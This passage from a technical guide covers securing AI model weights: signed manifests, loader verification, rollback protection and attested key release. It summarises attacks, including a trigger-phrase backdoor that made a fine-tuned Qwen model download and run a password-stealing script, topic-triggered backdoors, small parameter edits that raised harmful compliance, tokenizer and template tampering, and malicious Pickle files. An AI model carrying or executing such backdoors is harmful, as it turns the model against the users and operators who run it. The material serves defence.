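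Anyone can close this gap by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, but only if they know exactly how it was first done. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for converted weights. None recorded the software environment that produced the files. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the 4-bit files for four repositories from the published information, and none matched. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic and the precise format of each part of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm.

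A laboratory that converts its own checkpoints can record details that outsiders don't have. The new manifest should contain the conversion settings, software version, compiler settings, processor type, and hashes of the original's manifest and any calibration data. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting gave identical results on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. With that setting, another team can repeat the conversion on a second machine before anyone signs.

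### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has adopted model signing more fully than any other large publisher. Since March 2025, it has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature can't be used to detect changes made between training and signing.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype tried by Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle automatically signs a model with the uploader's identity during upload, and access rules limit who can sign for an organisation. The study describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment, so it is weak evidence of routine use.

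Elsewhere, signing is still uncommon. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it was changed. Fewer systems check signatures than create them. Red Hat ships a tool that checks models on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster. Kliukovkin has proposed built-in checks for KServe, a model-serving platform, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026. The OMS tool's listing described version 1.1.1 as alpha software, so a company should test it on full-size checkpoints before relying on it.

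### Common errors

Many companies sign only the weights. An attacker can then swap two entries in the tokenizer so that the model reads "now" as "not", while every weight still matches its hash. Code in the checkpoint folder is more dangerous, because it may run with the loading server's permissions. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that arrange a user's message before the model reads it. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs stops this attack, but signing only the weights does not. Publishers rarely sign the whole release, because they expect users to edit templates and configuration files. A company that edits a template after release should issue a new manifest, which takes seconds because the hashes of the weights stay the same.

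Another error is to keep the only trusted hash beside the weights, where an attacker who can write to the storage can replace both. The attacker can also delete the signature, which works if the loader accepts unsigned models. The key that checks the signature is also at risk if it comes from the same place as the model. NVIDIA tells customers to download its certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate. Customers should download the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through another channel, and install it on their servers before they download any models.

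## Verifying a checkpoint before loading it

A manifest protects a server only if the loader, the program that reads the weights into memory, checks it every time and stops when a check fails. The loader must also finish checking before it interprets any file, because some files can run code as soon as a program opens them.

### The procedure

1. Fetch the manifest and its signature. Treat both as untrusted, and reject anything far larger than the expected 50 kilobytes or so.
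2. Check the signature over the exact bytes of the manifest, then check that it comes from the expected signer, which for an inference server is the release key.
3. Hash the manifest and compare the result with the anchor. Compare the model's name and version with the ones the deployment system requested.
4. Hash every listed file and compare the results with the manifest.
5. Compare the folder with the list. Reject the checkpoint if a file is missing, or if the folder contains an unlisted file or a link to somewhere else.
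6. Parse the files and load the weights.

If any step fails, the loader should load nothing, raise an alarm and leave the previous model running. It should also treat an unreachable anchor as a failure, because otherwise an attacker could skip step 3 by blocking the connection.

Sigstore's tool handles steps 2, 4 and 5:

```
model_signing verify /models/chat-large \
  --signature model.sig \
  --trust_config lab-trust.json \
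  --identity "$RELEASE_IDENTITY" \
  --identity_provider "$LOGIN_PROVIDER"
```

The tool has no default trusted signer, so the operator has to name one. The company has to write step 3 itself because the tool has no information about which version a server should be running.

Suppose the checkpoint is version 42 of the three-file model from the manifest example. The loader might report:

| What the attacker does | Failing step | Report |
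|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Version 42 verified, 3 files |
| Changes one byte of the weights | 4 | `model.safetensors`: expected a07c..., found 19e2... |
| Adds a file | 5 | `adapter_config.json` is not in the manifest |
| Changes the weights and signs a new manifest with another key | 2 | Signature valid, signer not trusted |
| Puts back version 41 with its genuine manifest | 3 | Found version 41, expected 42 |

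In the fourth row, the signature is mathematically valid but comes from the wrong signer. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar deception from May 2026. Attackers copied the description of an OpenAI model into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, whose scripts installed password-stealing software. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the number. If they had signed the files, a loader that accepted any valid signature would have accepted the files. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions avoid this by specifying the one email address that may sign the model.

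### Files that change after the check

If a loader hashes a file and then reads it again to load it, an attacker who controls the storage can return the genuine file the first time and an altered one the second time. Copying the files to a local disk before checking them stops this attacker, but not someone who can write to that disk.

Reading each shard only once is safer. The loader copies the shard into private memory, hashes that copy, and parses the same copy only if the hash matches. Holding a 5-gigabyte shard during the check therefore takes 5 gigabytes of memory. Programs that map a file into memory need more care, because the operating system can discard part of the file from memory and read it from storage again later. The new bytes may differ from those the loader hashed.

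Another remedy is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block against a Merkle tree as the machine reads it from disk. Tinfoil, which runs models on confidential hardware, puts weights on read-only dm-verity volumes, according to its *Attestation Architecture*. If someone changes a block after the server has started, the next read of that block from disk fails. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the tree for the example model takes up about 16 gigabytes, but the server needs only the 32-byte root in advance.

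These methods don't protect weights from changes made in memory after loading. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, could help by proving that particular weights produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on a model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the weights, which is done once per model, took 39 minutes. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

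Creating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. That is too much for every reply, but proving one in 10,000 would add about 0.7% to GPU time. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, so FlashProve isn't yet a substitute for protecting the server.

### Old checkpoints with genuine signatures

An attacker may want to bring back version 41 because it has a known weakness. Its signature and hashes are genuine, and its manifest may still match an anchor, since companies keep anchors for old versions. The loader therefore needs a trusted record of which version is current.

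The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, uses version numbers and expiry dates to keep clients from accepting outdated software. One signed file lists the hashes of the available software. A second lists the current version of each such list, and a third points to the second. The publisher signs the third file most often, and it expires soonest. A client rejects any of these files that has expired or has a lower version number than the copy it last accepted.

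A company can use the same idea for checkpoints by regularly signing a short statement:

```
release 118 | chat-large version 42 | manifest 71e5... | expires Monday 21:00
```

A server that has accepted release 118 will refuse release 117. A new server has no earlier release to compare with, so it relies on the signed statement's expiry time. If statements last 12 hours, an attacker who withholds new ones can keep a server on an old release for 12 hours at most. Shorter lifetimes reduce this window, but if the signing service is down for longer than a statement lasts, no server can load a model. Servers also need a clock that the attacker can't set back.

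The release number should be separate from the model version. If version 42 is faulty, the operators can sign release 119, which points to version 41. Servers then accept the older model because the new release number is higher than the previous one.

The last accepted release number must itself be protected from rollback. Tinfoil warns that someone can restore an older copy of its optional writable volumes, even though they are encrypted. If a server kept the number on such a volume, restoring a copy made before release 118 would erase the record of that release. The control plane or a counter in the machine's security chip is a better place to store the number.

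### Resharded and converted checkpoints

The inference servers may need a checkpoint split into 64 shards when the training cluster wrote it as 400. Resharding changes every file hash even if the weights stay the same, so the company has to create a new manifest that contains the hash of the old one.

Resharding is easy to verify because it only moves numbers around. A checking program reassembles each tensor (a named block of weights, such as one matrix) from the original and resharded files and compares the hashes, which should match exactly. Some inference software also joins several matrices into one or swaps rows and columns, so the manifest has to record those steps for the program to reverse them. Sigstore's tool can hash only files and sections of files, so the company has to write its own program to compare tensors.

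Converting weights to fewer bits changes the numbers themselves, so the checker has to repeat the conversion instead.

In both cases, the loader should accept the new manifest only if the approved conversion job signed it and its parent is an approved release. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, recommend tying every claim about a model's origin to the hash of the exact files, so that nobody can attach the claim to another model. If testers find a backdoor in version 42, the company can also use the parent links to find every converted copy and withdraw those too.

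### Updates sent from memory to memory

Reinforcement-learning updates that go straight from memory to memory have no file to hash. The sender and receiver can verify the memory contents instead:

1. The training job hashes each tensor and signs the list of hashes with an update number.
2. It writes the weights into a spare buffer on the inference machine.
3. The inference machine withdraws the remote key that let the sender write there.
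4. It checks the signature and update number, then hashes the buffer and compares the results.
5. It switches to the new weights between requests.

Step 3 has to come before step 4, because anyone who still had the remote key could alter the buffer after the check.

If the sender transmits only the weights that changed, the receiver should hash both the changes and the complete checkpoint they produce. Applying genuine changes to the wrong earlier version produces weights that do not match any trained model.

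Checking the weights takes a reasonable amount of time. At the hashing rate assumed earlier, 64 cores take about 5.5 seconds, or 0.9% of a ten-minute interval, to check the 512 gigabytes that each inference server receives in the published 2.05 TB system. The spare buffer may be a bigger problem because it must hold a second copy of the weights. A server without room for one has to stop answering requests, overwrite the old weights, and resume only after the check succeeds.

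### Keys released only to attested hardware

A company that sends weights to someone else's data centre can't be sure that the operator will run an honest loader. It can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that proves what it is running. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software image that will run them, and gives the key to a key-management service with conditions for its release.
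2. The operator starts the image in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read.
3. A verifier sends the machine a new random number.
4. The machine returns evidence about its processor, GPU and software, tied to that number.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, and a GPU in an unapproved state.
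6. The key service confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the protected machine, which decrypts the weights.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying evidence from an earlier start that used the expected software. But the evidence covers the software that starts the machine, not the weights, which arrive later. Tinfoil links the weights to the evidence with a chain of hashes. The processor's signed report covers the hash of a configuration file, and that file contains the root hash of the volume that holds the weights. Without such a chain, the software image must include a loader that checks the signed manifest.

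This arrangement also enforces the checks. If an operator removes the manifest check from the image, the evidence changes and the key service does not release the key. The operator can still shut the machine down, and a bug in the inference software can still leak weights, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

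In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. The manifest sets the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model and lets the model's builder withdraw access later. Withdrawing access can block new key requests, but it can't recover weights that someone has already extracted.

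Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how a workload obtains the key to encrypted weights. The workload first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor, and the GPU if the builder requires it, then sign evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key for that launch. The broker checks the signatures, certificates, revocation status and freshness. If every check passes, it encrypts the weights' key so that only that workload can decrypt it.

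The standard comes with 91 conformance checks: 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. All test the protocol's logic with artificial certificates, and none verifies a GPU's cryptographic evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. A vendor that passes all 91 checks has therefore shown that its code follows the protocol, but not that its hardware protects weights.

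OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. This is better evidence, but an H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the 2 TB example model would need at least 25. A buyer should ask for a test on the exact machines that will hold the model.

The standard also fails if an attacker extracts a signing key from the hardware. The attacker can then write false evidence for an ordinary computer, include their own transport key and sign it with the stolen key. The broker accepts the valid signature and releases the key to the weights. Revoking the stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft. OPAQUE acknowledges that physical attacks on these chips are real. Builders can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to listed machines in guarded buildings and investigating any request from an unexpected network.

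### Backdoors behind valid signatures

The checks so far confirm that a server has the files someone approved, but those files may still be harmful. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, shows how cheaply someone can produce a harmful model. The company trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 normal examples and 125 poisoned ones, in which a trigger phrase led the model to download and run a script. Training took about two and a half hours and cost around $8.

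The model ran the script in all 50 tests with the phrase and behaved correctly in all 50 without it. With so few tests, a failure rate of up to about 6% could still produce the same result, but an attack doesn't have to work every time to succeed. When ProjectDiscovery connected the model to OpenAI's Codex coding tool, the script stole project passwords. The weights contained only the script's web address, so an attacker could replace the script months later without changing the weights' hashes.

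Searching for suspicious phrases won't reliably find these backdoors. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five models, with a trigger that depends on the subject of a request instead of a fixed phrase.

The change to the weights can also be very small. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all in the part that feeds stored memories into the model's calculations. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of harmful requests in one benchmark and 64% in another, compared with 0.9% and zero without it.

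The researchers also built a loader check that uses a signed manifest. It accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the altered one, which is good evidence that manifests work against changes made after signing. The check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint when the publisher signed the manifest. Checking only part of a model is risky. The altered parameters would fill about 66 megabytes in a 16-bit format. If they lay in one continuous run, a loader that checked a random 1% of the model's 1-megabyte blocks would miss them about half the time. A loader that checked only the large memory table would always miss them, because the attack left the table unchanged.

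Attackers can also obtain a genuine signature. In May 2026 a group stole credentials from software projects and published malicious packages through the projects' own release systems. The packages carried valid Sigstore signatures and signed build records, according to Xakep's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026). The packages would have passed a check for the expected signer. Two-person approval could have helped only if the approvers had compared the release's hash with the hash of a tested version.

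In a joint paper summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. They say that no amount of testing can establish what a file is. The order makes sense because a test result applies only to the exact files tested. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

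Testing is still necessary, because a publisher can sign a bad model. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) cites the SolarWinds attack, in which software with a hidden backdoor went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature. Since tests can miss a rare trigger, a company should also limit what the model can do. A server that can't open connections to the internet couldn't have downloaded ProjectDiscovery's script.

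### File formats that run code

Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the server, so a malicious Pickle file can take over the machine before the model runs. F5 Labs, a security research group that Help Net Security cites, warns that a clean scan by a model-sharing site doesn't guarantee that a file is safe.

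Loading a Pickle file can run code contained in it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only each tensor's description and values. Loaders should accept safetensors or a similar data-only format and refuse Pickle, even when the signature is valid. A company that has to use an old Pickle file can convert it on an isolated machine with no network access or passwords, then sign the converted copy.

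A safe weight format doesn't help if the checkpoint folder also contains Python code that the loader runs. Many models with new designs need such code. Engineers should review it, put it in the server's approved software image, and turn off the option that lets the loader run code from the folder.

Tan and colleagues combine these rules in a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model. The gate quarantines a model that is in an unsafe format and has no signer, and records what is missing. If the model then tries to open unexpected network connections during a trial run in an isolated environment, the gate blocks the model. They have not yet measured how well the proposed gate works or how many harmless models it would quarantine or block.

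### Enforcing the checks at deployment

Engineers will eventually forget a check that they have to run by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that automates the check on Kubernetes clusters by adding a verification step that must succeed before the inference program starts. The tool checks only workloads that an administrator has labelled, so the cluster also needs a rule that rejects unlabelled ones. The inference program reads the files again after the check, so they could change in between unless the storage is read-only and verified.

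According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the option `--ignore_unsigned_files` makes the tool ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient when a download adds harmless files, but it needs particular care because some loaders automatically apply an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights, if they find one in the folder. An attacker could add an adapter that changes the model's behaviour while every signed file still matched its hash.

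Ignoring only specific paths is safer. IBM, for example, ignores two Git paths. Better still, the loader can copy the files named in the manifest into an empty folder and load from there.

### Acceptance tests

The tester should first confirm that an untouched checkpoint loads, because a loader that rejects everything would pass all the tests below. The last two tests reflect requirements in NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*.

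| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Change one byte in the weights, then one in the tokenizer | Rejected both times, with the file's name |
| Delete a listed file, then add an unlisted adapter | Rejected both times |
| Sign the manifest with a valid training-job certificate | Rejected by an inference server |
| Restore last month's checkpoint with its signature and manifest | Rejected, on a new server as well as an old one |
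| Block access to the anchor | No new model loads; an alarm sounds |
| Replace a shard after hashing but before loading | The server loads the original bytes or stops |
| Sign a harmless Pickle file that would create a marker file | Rejected; no marker file appears |
| Resend an earlier memory-to-memory update | Rejected because of its number |
| Start a workload without the verification label | The cluster refuses to run it |
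| Request a key with recorded evidence, then with GPU protection off | No key either time |
| Read the logs after a successful key release | They identify the machine and the decision but contain no keys or weights |

The tester should repeat the file tests for every way a server can obtain a model, including a local cache, a restart after a crash and an emergency copy by an administrator. Engineers often write the code for these routes separately, so one may skip verification. If the restart route does, an attacker could crash the server to make it load a tampered model.
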